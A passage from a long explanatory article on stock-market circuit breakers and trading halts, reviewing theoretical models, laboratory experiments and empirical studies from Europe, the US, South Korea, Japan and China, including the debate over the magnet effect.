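Neither kind of order accounts for everything a buyer would want to know, and the problem grows with the volume of selling. If enough buyers wait for the market to settle, their absence keeps the price falling.

During a halt, the exchange can show how many shares are for sale and gather offers before anyone trades. Buyers then have a better idea of the price they will pay, so more of them come back. But if the exchange reveals nothing about the waiting orders, they are as unsure as before. Greenwald and Stein argue only that properly designed halts may help.

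Kodres and O'Brien (1994) made a related case for price limits. Many investors can't watch the market all day, and the price may move a long way before their orders go through. Price limits partly insure them against that movement. In their model, some price limits make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, explain that the benefit goes to traders who can't afford to monitor prices continually. They also cite an objection by Fong (1996). If traders know that a halt will alert them to trouble, they may watch the market less, which leaves fewer of them ready to trade between halts and makes ordinary price swings larger.

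### Why people hurry before a stop

All of these benefits come during or after the halt. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, considered what traders do before a halt. If they expect one, they may trade earlier, which can make prices more volatile. *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the British government, describes the motive as anxiety about losing the chance to trade.

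A small example with made-up numbers shows how this works. A fund has to sell 2,000 shares today to make a payment. Large sales push the price down, so selling all the shares at once costs the fund $2,000 in lower prices, while selling half now and half this afternoon costs only $500 each time. But if a circuit breaker closes the market before the afternoon, the fund has to borrow money at a cost of $5,000. With a chance *q* of closure, selling in two halves has an expected cost of

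$500 + (1 − q) × $500 + q × $5,000 = $1,000 + $4,500q.

| Chance that the market closes first | Expected cost of selling in two halves | Cost of selling everything now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 10% | $1,450 | $2,000 |
| 30% | $2,350 | $2,000 |
| 60% | $3,700 | $2,000 |

The fund should wait if the chance of closure is below about 22% and sell everything now if it is higher. Other funds face the same choice, and each one that sells now pushes the price closer to the trigger. If their combined sales raise the chance of closure from 10% to 30%, a fund that planned to wait now has reason to sell too, even though no fund has learned anything new about what the shares are worth.

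Whether the fund needs to hurry depends heavily on how long the halt lasts. If trading resumes after 15 minutes and the delay costs the fund only $500, selling in two halves costs at most $1,500 even when a halt is certain, so the fund never needs to hurry. Subrahmanyam also found that some traders may move to a smaller market if the halt will close both, taking some of the volatility with them.

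One remedy is to make the trigger less predictable. In *On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade* (1995), Subrahmanyam argued that halts called by exchange officials can work better than halts set off by a rule, because officials can use more information. For example, an official might halt trading after recognizing a typing error but leave the market open after a factory fire. Discretion also leaves traders less certain that a particular price will close the market.

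Halting at random can have a similar effect. Suppose the exchange closes the market only half the times the price reaches the trigger. The chance of closure falls from 30% to 15%, and selling in two halves costs the fund $1,675 on average, so it waits. But the exchange would also fail to stop half of the genuine panics.

### What a coming halt does to prices

Subrahmanyam's model assumes that some people have to trade. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that also explains why they trade. An earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) illustrates the model with a simple case that has one stock, two groups of investors and a circuit breaker that closes the market for the rest of the day after a 5% fall.

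1. *The optimists borrow to buy.* One group is more hopeful about the stock than the other. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford.
2. *A closure makes borrowing too dangerous.* While the market is open, the optimists can sell some shares if the price drops. Once it closes they can't, and a further fall in the stock's value could leave them unable to repay. They therefore insist on being free of debt when trading stops.
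3. *The pessimists have to buy.* To pay off their loans, the optimists sell shares to the pessimists, who will buy only at a price that they themselves consider fair.
4. *The price falls before the closure.* Investors know that the price at the trigger will be low, so they pay less for shares as the trigger gets closer. The optimists also begin to sell early.

In normal trading, the price lies between the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth:

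1 ÷ price = (optimists' share of wealth ÷ optimists' valuation) + (pessimists' share of wealth ÷ pessimists' valuation).

Suppose optimists own 90% of the wealth and value the stock at $100, while pessimists own 10% and value it at $98. The normal price is about $99.80. When the circuit breaker closes the market, the price falls to $98 because only the pessimists' valuation then counts. That is a drop of $1.80 without any bad news. If the pessimists owned half of the wealth, the normal price would be about $99 and the drop only about $1. The circuit breaker therefore lowers the price more when pessimists own less of the wealth.

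This also explains why prices become more volatile near the trigger. Bad news lowers the value of the stock, but it also makes a closure more likely, which moves the price further down, toward the pessimists' valuation.

In the draft's main example, the optimists are right about the stock and the pessimists value it at most 2% lower. Volatility never goes much above 3.2% a day without a circuit breaker, but with one it reaches 6% at the trigger if a quarter of the day has passed, and 4.5% if three-quarters has. The circuit breaker also lowers the price by up to 1.2% early in the day, but by at most 0.3% late in the day, when a closure would lock people in for less time. A 15-minute halt should therefore do less harm than the model's closure, which lasts the rest of the day.

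Chen and colleagues define the magnet effect as an increase in the chance that the price will reach the trigger within a given time, compared with the same market without a circuit breaker. The increase is negligible when the price is far from the trigger and grows as the price approaches it, until the chance is close to 100% in both markets. An exchange that relies on how often its market fell by 5% before it had a circuit breaker will therefore underestimate how often a 5% circuit breaker will stop trading, and may set the trigger too close.

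The circuit breaker also has benefits in this model. It makes very large daily price swings less likely, though medium-sized ones become more common. It can also limit the losses of investors with wrong beliefs, who lose money on average when they trade. But closing the market hurts investors who trade for good reasons, such as sharing a risk with someone better able to bear it. The final version of the paper concludes that a circuit breaker can make investors as a whole better or worse off, depending on whether mistaken speculation or risk sharing accounts for more of the trading.

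Chen and colleagues deliberately began with a market in which nobody lacks information and orders go through smoothly. That makes the harms of a halt easy to see, but it leaves out the benefits Greenwald and Stein described. The result also depends on the optimists being in debt. If they had enough money of their own to hold every share, they wouldn't have to sell any to the pessimists before a closure.

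The final version also tests the model on trades from 2013 to 2020 in E-mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Chen and colleagues measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger throughout this period, so they didn't have to rely on the few occasions when trading stopped. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading increased, and sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises.

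All of this fits the model, but the market nears a trigger only after a large fall, and large falls tend to bring heavy trading and volatility with or without a circuit breaker. The acceleration near the trigger is better evidence than the rise itself, though a worsening panic could also cause it.

### Runs, and better triggers

A halt is most likely to help in a market run, when investors sell because they expect others to sell. Bernardo and Welch (2004) described how this can happen among investors who would prefer to keep their shares. Each fears needing cash later, when everyone else is selling too. By selling today they avoid having to sell after the others, but they also lower the price for everyone who hasn't sold yet. Magnani and Munro (2018) note in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers* that Draus and Van Achter (2016) used this model to study whether halts can curb runs.

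In a run of this kind, a halt stops frightened people from selling unnecessarily, but it also blocks people who need the cash. Suppose a halt saves each frightened investor $1 and costs each needy one $6. If 10 of 100 sellers are needy, the halt saves the frightened ones $90 and costs the needy ones $60, so it does more good than harm. If 20 are needy, it saves $80 and costs $120. An exchange can't easily tell the two groups apart, because both place the same sell orders.

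A better trigger might separate runs from ordinary bad news. Madhavan (1992) proposed tying it to recent trading volume and the bid-ask spread. A price can fall a long way on real news while many people are still willing to trade, but a very wide spread suggests that traders are withdrawing. He also wanted exchanges to switch to periodic auctions instead of stopping trading, because auctions would keep producing prices that people could learn from. In *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019) modeled a halt that starts when volatility, rather than the price, reaches a set level. They found that this reduces the extra volatility that builds up before a halt, though they describe the design as a first step.

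Such triggers can still go off at the wrong time. Sifat and Mohamad liken the dynamic circuit breaker at CME, the exchange that trades E-mini futures, to Madhavan's idea. But *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) studies cases in which dynamic circuit breakers stopped trading immediately after economic data was released, when prices have good reason to move quickly.

According to Vereckey, Chen advises looking for direct evidence that trading has become disorderly rather than relying on the price alone. He saw no obvious signs that the market was working badly before American circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020. He also recommends a wider trigger in markets that are normally more volatile. China introduced a 5% trigger in January 2016, and it stopped trading on two of its first four days.

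### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, economists can run the same small market with and without a trading halt, which they can't do with a real crash. For *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*, Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999) recruited 72 people, nearly all of them master's students at Georgia Tech, for nine markets of eight traders each. Participants traded certificates that paid a cash dividend at the end of each three-minute period. They kept a tenth of their trading profits and earned about $30 on average. In every third period, two of the eight traders in each market had private information about future dividends.

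In three of the markets, a large enough price move could end trading for the rest of the period. In another three, it could stop trading for 30 seconds, and the last three had no halts. The researchers drew a card to decide whether to stop trading, with a 50% chance of a halt after a moderate price move and a 90% chance after a larger one.

| | Closure for the period | 30-second halt | No halts |
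|---|---|---|---|
| Trades per minute while open | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Trades per period | 2.8 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Final price consistent with the private information | 12 of 18 periods | 14 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

The threat of closure made people trade about 40% faster, while the threat of a short halt made almost no difference. Both results fit the example of the fund. One student facing closure "tried to get that first trade in ASAP". Nobody facing a short halt mentioned hurrying, and one said it gave them more time to think. The randomness in the trigger didn't stop people from rushing, at least at odds this high.

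Neither kind of halt had a clear effect on how far prices strayed from the certificates' true value or on how much traders earned. Halts may have kept some private information out of prices (last row of the table), but with only 18 periods in each group, the differences could be due to chance.

Prices in that experiment often had a good reason to move, because some traders knew something the others didn't. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2002), in *Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty about the Presence of Informed Agents*, gave halts a better chance to help. Before each period, traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that two of them had private information. When nobody did, a certificate was worth $5 on average, and any large move away from $5 was a mistake. People sometimes make this mistake because they take a random run of trades as a sign that somebody knows something. They did so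 in 13 of the 47 periods without private information in an earlier experiment by Camerer and Weigelt.

This is transitory volatility, which a pause is supposed to calm, but neither kind of halt reduced it. Short halts seemed to make it worse in the later periods. Time to think helps only if people have useful information to consider, and Ackert and colleagues suggest that the pause instead gave traders time to dwell on irrelevant information and convince themselves that others knew more than they did.

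Magnani and Munro tested this idea by varying how much people could learn during a halt. They put 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz into groups of four. Each student started every round with one asset. The first to sell got 8 points, the second 6, the third 4 and the last 2. Anyone who held on until the round ended had an even chance of a good outcome, worth 20 points. In a bad outcome, the computer sold the remaining assets at whatever prices were left. Everyone saw a new signal about the outcome every four seconds.

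The group did best if nobody sold, but students sold far too early. With the more accurate signals and no circuit breaker, the first sale came on average when the chance of a bad outcome was only 58%. At that point, holding was worth about 9.6 points on average even to someone who expected to be last in line, compared with 8 for selling. Magnani and Munro think a dislike of risk may explain the early sales.

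In half the conditions, the market froze for ten seconds if a second student tried to sell within three seconds of the first. Two more signals arrived during the freeze. The table shows how the freeze changed the groups' earnings, as a share of the maximum possible points, when the outcome was good.

| | Accurate signals (right 67.5% of the time) | Weak signals (right 53% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
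| All rounds after the first five | 6.7 points higher | 5.6 points lower |
| Second half of the session | 6.9 points higher | 2.4 points lower, possibly by chance |

As students gained experience, the benefit with accurate signals lasted, but the harm with weak signals shrank. With weak signals, students also rushed to sell as Subrahmanyam predicted, making the first sale about three seconds earlier when a freeze was possible. This effect was also no longer statistically clear in the second half of the session.

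A freeze could also bunch sales together. In one round, bad signals kept arriving while the market was frozen, and by the time it reopened the chance of a bad outcome was above 95%. Two students then sold almost at once. They were right to sell, so the freeze did not help them, and in a real market such a burst of selling might alarm other traders.

### How far the laboratory results reach

The main strength of these experiments is that the researchers know what the asset is worth. If the price moves away from $5 in a period without private information, the price is wrong, whereas economists can argue for years about whether prices in a real crash were wrong. The experiments also compare groups that differ only in the rule, apart from chance differences between participants.

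The experiments are much less useful for estimating the size of an effect on an exchange. Their participants were groups of four or eight students playing for small sums, who couldn't borrow, move to another exchange or use trading algorithms. Borrowing causes the trouble in Chen's model, so none of these experiments tests that model. Professional traders might also panic less than students, or be quicker to exploit the rule.

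The students also met halts far more often than investors do. In the markets that could close, trading lasted on average only 88 of the 180 seconds in a period, so the students had plenty of practice at trying to trade before a halt. The American market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on only five days between 1988 and the spring of 2020, and most investors had never seen a halt before March 2020.

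## Observed markets after a halt

On a real exchange, researchers can see how the market behaved after trading resumed, but they have to estimate how it would have behaved if trading had never stopped. Much of their disagreement about halts comes from making that estimate in different ways.

### Why markets usually look calmer afterward

The simplest way to judge a halt is to compare the minutes after it with the minutes before it. A circuit breaker stops trading only when prices have just moved unusually far, so this comparison makes the halt look effective even if it does nothing.

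Suppose a share's price swings by 30 cents in a rough ten-minute period and by 10 cents in a calm one, and one period in five is rough, at random. The average swing is 14 cents. An exchange that halts trading after every rough period will see swings of 30 cents before its halts and an average of 14 cents after them. Swings fall by more than half, but they would have fallen just as much without the halts.

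Statisticians use the term *regression to the mean* for this tendency of more ordinary measurements to follow extreme ones. In real markets, rough periods cluster, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If half of all rough periods are followed immediately by another, the average swing after a halt is 20 cents, still a third lower than before.

*Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, a study of American halts in single stocks, reports that volume, bid-ask spreads and short-term volatility surge around the price moves that trigger a halt, then gradually return to normal.

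The same effect could mislead a chatbot's operator. If bad replies are rare, the reply after a bad one will usually be fine whether or not the software resets the session. Microsoft capped Bing's conversations after some unusually alarming reports, so the following weeks might well have looked better even without the cap.

### Calmer but more expensive trading in Europe

*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the European Union's markets regulator, compares markets before and after trading halts. It covers 10,000 financial instruments on European exchanges from April to December 2016, counting a share that trades on two exchanges as two instruments. Circuit breakers stopped trading 8,896 times on 3,360 of them. On most exchanges these halts lasted about four minutes.

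The researchers kept 4,250 halts for their main test. For each one, they measured the bid-ask spread and how much the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices varied before and after the halt. The table shows the average changes for stocks, in basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with an equally long period before the halt.

| | First two minutes | First five minutes | First ten minutes |
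|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 0.39 higher, possibly by chance | 0.36 lower | 1.70 lower |
| Bid-ask spread | 3.44 wider | 1.84 wider | 0.79 wider |

Over ten minutes, trading was slightly calmer but cost slightly more. On a €100 share, the spread widened by less than a cent.

Volatility was no lower in the first two minutes after trading reopened, and the decline appeared only over longer periods. If the pause itself calmed people, one might expect trading to be calmest right after it. Guillaumie and colleagues suggest that traders are still unsure of the price just after the reopening. They may be right, but a market that was settling down on its own could produce the same figures.

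The choice of halts also favored a good result. The researchers left out halts in the first and last 15 minutes of the day, halts with too little data, and any halt within ten minutes of another in the same stock. The last exclusion was reasonable, because the comparison required ten minutes of ordinary trading on each side of a halt. But if prices moved so sharply after trading resumed that the exchange had to halt it again five minutes later, the first halt had arguably failed, and the main test didn't count it. Guillaumie and colleagues acknowledge that repeated halts are the clearest cases of market stress, when a halt may be most necessary.

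The researchers looked separately at halts in quick succession on June 24, 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union. European exchanges halted trading 1,250 times that day, and 658 of those halts came within ten minutes of another in the same stock. The researchers treated each run of halts as a single event and compared the ten minutes before the first halt with the ten minutes after the last. Volatility fell by 24 basis points and spreads narrowed by 60, which made trading cheaper.

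These improvements are much larger than those in the main test, but the comparison is also more biased toward finding improvement. Before the first halt in a run, prices were heading for a stop, and after the last halt, by definition, the stock traded for ten minutes without another. Some improvement was therefore almost certain. For the isolated halts of that day, volatility fell by about 9 basis points, and the narrowing of spreads could have been due to chance.

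Guillaumie and colleagues say they lack a control group and explain why one is hard to find. Many European exchanges keep their triggers secret, which makes it hard to identify stocks that nearly reached the trigger for comparison. Similar companies whose shares kept trading are an imperfect comparison, because a halt in one company's shares can affect trading in the others.

They did find a comparison for a different question, whether the auction that ends a halt helps traders find the right price. In large companies, prices ten minutes after a halt had on average reversed about a fifth of the move before it, suggesting that some of these moves had gone too far. Part of this correction happened in the auctions. For every 1% by which the later price differed from what the earlier move predicted, the auction had already moved the price about 0.3% in the right direction, compared with only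 about 0.1% for the exchanges' routine midday auctions. This gives some support to Greenwald and Stein's argument that gathering orders before anyone trades helps buyers and sellers settle on a price. However, the comparison isn't close, because midday auctions are scheduled and don't take place in the middle of a scare.

### Four halts in March 2020

The American market-wide circuit breaker stops all stock trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Before 2020, the breaker had stopped trading on only one day, October 27, 1997, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020). Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004), cited by Guillaumie and colleagues, concluded that the 1997 halts did not calm the market and left fewer standing orders the next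 day.

As COVID-19 spread in March 2020, the circuit breaker stopped trading four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | Down 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

Three of the halts came within six minutes of the 9:30 opening. On March 16 the index crossed the trigger one second after the market opened, before the opening auctions for most of its 500 companies had finished.

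The index ended three of the four days below the level at which trading had stopped. That doesn't mean the halts failed. Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, explains that the people who proposed circuit breakers in 1988 expected a pause only to keep prices from overshooting, not to reverse their direction. New information also arrived after trading resumed. Much of the late decline on March 16 followed President Trump's remark that the virus might not be under control until July or August.

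The New York Stock Exchange pointed out that on three of the four days, prices stayed near the 7% mark for most of the remaining session. The index also never reached the 13% trigger. This is encouraging, but a market that had fallen 7% by 9:35 might have stopped there without a halt. The halts also did not calm the market across the week, since the index rose 9.3% on March 13, the day after the second halt, and fell 12% on the next trading day.

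The exchanges studied the episode at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended and that the halts appeared to have had the effect of "calming volatility in the market, without causing harm". It recommended making the existing rules permanent without changes.

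The group's members represented the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Its advisers came from the asset manager BlackRock, the bank Morgan Stanley, and four trading firms: Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street and Virtu Financial. Few people knew more about how the halts had worked. But the exchanges were judging rules they had written, much as Microsoft alone judged its own cap on Bing, so a favorable verdict from them carries less weight than one from outsiders would.

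The exchanges did find that the overnight price limit on S&P 500 futures could be improved. At the time, the futures couldn't fall more than 5% overnight, and they had hit that limit before each of the three morning halts. Their prices therefore couldn't reflect how much further traders expected stocks to fall, which may be one reason the stock market dropped so quickly when it opened.

In October 2020, on the advice of an earlier industry task force, the futures exchange CME widened the overnight limit to 7%. It also began reopening these contracts five minutes before stocks during a 15-minute halt, so that stock traders would have a recent price to go by. Greenwald and Stein recommended this kind of halt, in which people learn something before they have to trade. The task force also considered preventing halts just after the opening, but decided against it.

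### What outside comparisons add

*Circuit breakers and market quality* (2022), another favorable study of March 2020, found that stock returns stabilized, trading became cheaper and selling pressure eased after the halts. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global industry group, wrote the paper, and the federation announced it in a press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*.

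This was another before-and-after comparison, so some improvement was likely in any case. The early halts also left very little prior trading to measure, about four minutes on March 9 and one second on March 16. The researchers compared companies at the bottom of the S&P 500 with companies just outside it and found no significant difference. But the circuit breaker stopped trading in both groups, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without a halt. One less favorable finding was that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after halts in single stocks.

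Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, used difference-in-differences, a method that measures how much something changed around a halt and subtracts the change in a comparison group that had no halt. If volatility fell by 10 points after a halt and by 15 points in the comparison group, the method estimates that the halt raised volatility by 5 points, even though the market looked calmer.

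By this measure, the halts of March 2020 increased volatility and widened spreads immediately after trading resumed. They also increased trading volume, particularly purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest. Li and Yao conclude that the halts helped to stabilize the market despite making conditions worse at first.

That conclusion is more favorable to halts than the volatility figures alone would support. Greenwald and Stein hoped a halt would bring extra buying of stocks that had fallen sharply, and the fact that it did counts in the circuit breaker's favor. But trading would naturally increase somewhat after people had to wait 15 minutes. A market-wide halt also stops trading in every American stock, which leaves none for comparison. Researchers have to use something else, such as another day, and few other days resembled those in March 2020.

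Under a separate American rule, a stock stops trading for five minutes when its own price moves too far. Moise (2023) found that these halts interfered with trading during the COVID-19 crash.

A halt can be useful even if it doesn't make prices calmer. Kodres notes that it gives exchanges time to finish processing trades. When traders suspect that their orders aren't going through properly, their mistrust adds to the panic. In futures markets, a halt also gives the clearing house, which guarantees that both sides of a trade will pay, time to check its members' finances and collect more money from those with losses.

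### Ten halts in South Korea

Four halts in one crash are too few to support many conclusions, but South Korea has recently had many more. On November 6, 2026, its exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes at 9:03 a.m. after the KOSPI, the country's main share index, fell more than 8%. This was the exchange's tenth use of a circuit breaker that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

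The Korean rule resembles the American one. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), a report on an earlier halt on July 28, explains that trading stops for 20 minutes if the index stays more than 8% down for over a minute. A ten-minute auction then sets a single price. A fall of 15% brings a second halt and auction, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

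The count of ten halts mainly shows how often the index fell 8%, because the circuit breaker does nothing until that has happened. The count is therefore weak evidence that the circuit breaker isn't working. Xinhua linked the July fall to tension in the Middle East, higher oil prices and worries about American interest rates. The November fall followed a drop in American technology stocks, after an election result that investors thought might slow the building of AI data centers. A 20-minute pause can't change any of these conditions, so even if every halt had prevented a panic, more bad news could still have triggered another halt.

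The number of halts doesn't show that they worked either. The exchange reopened after each one, but it would have done so even if every halt had made things worse. A magnet effect could even have increased the number.

A better test would compare the market after each halt with the market on days when the index fell 7% or 7.5% without reaching the trigger. Smaller price swings and narrower spreads after the halts than after the near misses would be evidence that the halts had helped. The comparison would be imperfect, because the days with halts would have been slightly worse to begin with, but it would be far more informative than a total.

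### Comparing halts with similar price moves

In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) made an early attempt at such a comparison for individual stocks. For each halt, they found "pseudohalts", periods of uninterrupted trading at the same time of day and of the same length. They also matched the size of the price change, after subtracting the movement of the overall market.

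After allowing for the size of the price move, volume on the first full trading day after a real halt was 230% higher than after a pseudohalt, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The extra volatility faded within hours, but the extra volume lasted into the third day.

This comparison may overstate how much halts increase volume and volatility, because exchange officials ordered them at their discretion, often because of news. Two stocks can both move 3% in an hour, but if one company is about to announce a merger, its shares will probably trade more heavily afterward with or without a halt. Lee and colleagues found that the amount of media coverage partly explained the volume and volatility after a halt, which suggests that news accounts for some of the difference.

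An automatic trigger avoids this problem, because no official decides which stocks to stop. After a sudden crash in May 2010, American exchanges began pausing trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved more than 10% within five minutes. From 2013, they gradually replaced this rule with one that limited moves to 5% from the recent average price.

Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, compared 195 of these pauses on Nasdaq with 1,755 price moves of more than 5% in five minutes, in the same stocks and the same direction, from just before the rules existed. For each pause, they calculated how much volatility had changed since an hour earlier, then subtracted the change around the matching moves.

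After a pause, volatility was about twice as high as it would have been without one, and it stayed high for roughly 30 minutes. Spreads were about 20% wider for the following hour. In the published version, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) also conclude that pauses add volatility rather than calm markets.

The pauses did help traders work out a new price, even though the price jumped around more afterward than it otherwise would have. Traders could still place and cancel orders while trading was stopped, and many placed orders against the direction of the price move. These orders seem to have been fairly serious, since traders later canceled about 70% of orders placed during a pause, compared with more than 80% in normal times.

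Hautsch and Horvath found no significant difference in these stocks' typical spreads, volume and volatility before and after the rules began, but their comparison still has weaknesses. The matching moves needed only to exceed 5%, while the first version of the rule required 10%, so some of the paused stocks may have been trading more violently to start with. The researchers also had to discard most of the 1,513 pauses in the period, largely because the stocks traded too little or another pause came within two hours. The market may also have changed between 2009 and 2014 in ways their checks didn't capture.

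### When the trigger is partly a matter of luck

In *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, Kasahara and Yamada (2026) found a way to compare stocks under the same rules. The Tokyo Stock Exchange delays the opening of a stock if incoming orders would move its price more than a set number of yen from the previous close. A limit of 30 yen is 3% of a 1,000-yen share but only 2% of a 1,500-yen share. If bad news would push both shares down by 2.5%, the exchange delays only the 1,500-yen share. Whether a stock pauses thus depends partly on its price in yen, which has little to do with how turbulent its trading would otherwise be.

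They used this accident to estimate the effect of pauses on Japan's 500 most valuable companies from 2014 to 2021. About 9% of openings involved a pause, usually lasting around three minutes. They estimated that a pause reduced volatility over the next half hour of trading by about 31% and narrowed spreads by 7.6 basis points.

In an ordinary comparison of paused and unpaused openings, by contrast, volatility was higher after a pause, even after allowing for differences among companies and days. This is because large news causes both the pause and the volatility. Comparing a stock with itself a few minutes earlier tends to overstate the benefit of a halt, while comparing it with stocks that didn't need one tends to understate it.

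Kasahara and Yamada also had records of every order, so they could see what traders did during a pause. At 9:00 on March 13, 2020, orders for Toyota shares pointed to a price of 5,850 yen, about 7% below the previous close of 6,309. The exchange delayed the opening and widened the permitted range every three minutes. New orders came in, and Toyota opened at 9:09 at 5,926 yen. Across all the pauses, about 14% of the initial price move had reversed by the time trading began, mainly because traders placed new orders against it.

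The method measures the effect only on stocks close to the trigger, where a slightly different limit would have changed the outcome, and not on stocks whose prices are plunging. A stock that opens late also misses the first few minutes of the morning, which may be among the most volatile of the day, so some of the benefit could come from starting later.

These limits help explain why Tokyo and Nasdaq give opposite results. The Tokyo pauses followed moves of as little as 1.5% to 3%, mostly in large companies before the day's trading had begun, and could end as soon as enough opposing orders arrived. The Nasdaq pauses interrupted trading already under way, followed much larger moves, and always lasted five minutes. Kasahara and Yamada say that neither study can separate the effects of these design differences from those of the different methods.

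The evidence that a pause can calm trading is stronger for Tokyo, but Nasdaq's sudden large moves are closer to an emergency. Even in Tokyo, pauses worked less well in the conditions most like an emergency. They reduced volatility less after overnight falls than after rises, less in stocks that had been very volatile the day before, and less when the whole market had moved sharply. Kasahara and Yamada suspect that potential buyers hold back at such times because they fear prices will keep falling.

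A halt may also protect shares other than the halted one. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, concluded that halts may not improve trading in the halted share but do help keep poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares when the market is falling. A study of only the halted share would miss this benefit.

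## Observed markets just before a halt: the magnet effect

A comparison of trading before and after a halt can miss harm that the rule does before it takes effect. If traders sell faster because they expect the market to close, the circuit breaker helps cause the fall that triggers it. The market may then look calmer after the halt only because the rush is over. Brogaard and Roshak (2016) made this objection to earlier research, according to Guillaumie and colleagues. Models by Subrahmanyam and by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues predict this magnet effect, but economists disagree about how often it occurs on real exchanges.

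### What would count as evidence

Sifat and Mohamad describe several signs that traders are reacting to a limit. As a falling price nears the limit, traders may send more sell orders. Some may cancel orders that set a minimum price and sell for whatever they can get. Buyers may also withdraw, which can lower the price even if no seller hurries.

Suppose trading will stop at $95 and the price is $95.20. A dealer normally buys from the public and resells within minutes, so a mistake costs her a few cents. This close to the limit, she may be unable to resell until the next day. To cover that risk, she offers to pay only $95.05, which brings the price closer to the limit.

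None of these signs proves a magnet effect, because bad news can produce all of them. Studying only the days when the price reached the limit can also make a magnet effect appear where there is none. Suppose a price moves up or down by one cent a minute on the toss of a coin, and trading stops once it has fallen ten cents. On every day when trading stops, the last two moves are downward. The last move takes the price from nine cents down to ten, and the move before it must have taken the price from eight to nine, because trading would already have stopped at ten. A researcher who looked only at those days would see the price heading straight for the limit, even though nobody had reacted to the limit.

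A convincing study therefore has to estimate how the price would have moved without a limit. Sifat and Mohamad consider the lack of such an estimate a weakness of most research on the subject.

### How 33 studies divide

Their survey lists 33 studies published up to early 2020, of which 21 report a magnet effect. One of the 21, a 2019 study of Malaysian shares, is doubtful. They list it in their table as finding a magnet effect, but in the text they describe its result as a moderate repellent effect, in which a price tends to turn back as it nears a limit.

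| Type of study | Number | Reporting a magnet effect |
|---|---|---|
| Futures | 5 | 2 |
| Shares | 28 | 19 |
| End-of-day prices | 12 | 7 |
| Prices within the day | 21 | 14 |
| Trading halts | 6 | 4 |
| Price limits and mixed rules | 27 | 17 |

The last two rows are approximate, because the survey doesn't label each study by type of rule and some rules are hard to classify. Egypt's exchange, for example, had a 5% price limit from 1997 to 2002 that ended the day's trading in a share once its price reached the limit.

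Studies of trading halts and studies of price limits find a magnet effect about equally often. Studies that use within-day data find it slightly more often than those that use end-of-day prices. The within-day data deserve more weight, because a closing price can't show whether people rushed to trade in the ten minutes before a limit was reached.

The difference between futures and shares is larger, although it rests on only five studies of futures. A plausible explanation is that futures often have close substitutes, so a trader who expects to be shut out of one contract may be able to use another and has less reason to rush. Arak and Cook (1997) studied Treasury bond futures on mornings after large overnight price changes and found that prices tended to reverse, with a mild repellent effect near the limit.

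The total of 21 out of 33 is a poor guide to how common the effect is, because it weights weak and strong studies equally and depends heavily on a few countries. Nine of the studies concern mainland China, of which four found a magnet effect and five did not.

Even studies of the same exchange disagree. *Can Price Limits Help When the Price is Falling?* found from records of individual trades in Shanghai that prices approached their daily limits faster, with more intense trading. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reached the opposite conclusion from 12 years of data on all ordinary domestic shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Most of these shares could move no more than 10% a day. In bear markets, the average fall per trade shrank from about 0.07% to 0.05% over the last 14 trades before a share hit its lower limit.

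Part of this disagreement may come from whether price changes are measured per trade or per minute. If each trade moves the price 30% less but trades arrive twice as fast, the price falls about 40% faster per minute. Wan and colleagues also found that trades got smaller near the limit, which they think may mean small investors were rushing in. That looks more like a magnet effect than their overall conclusion suggests.

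*The magnet effect of price limits* (Hsieh, Kim and Yang, 2009) applied a similar statistical model to prices in Taiwan and found that a price near its upper limit became more likely to rise again, and one near its lower limit more likely to fall again.

### October 27, 1997

In 1997, the American circuit breaker stopped stock trading when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by a set number of points. A fall of 350 points stopped trading for half an hour, and a fall of 550 points stopped it for an hour, or for the rest of the day if it happened late in the afternoon. On October 27, the Dow reached the 350-point trigger at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed at 3:06, and within 24 minutes the index was down 550 points and the market had closed.

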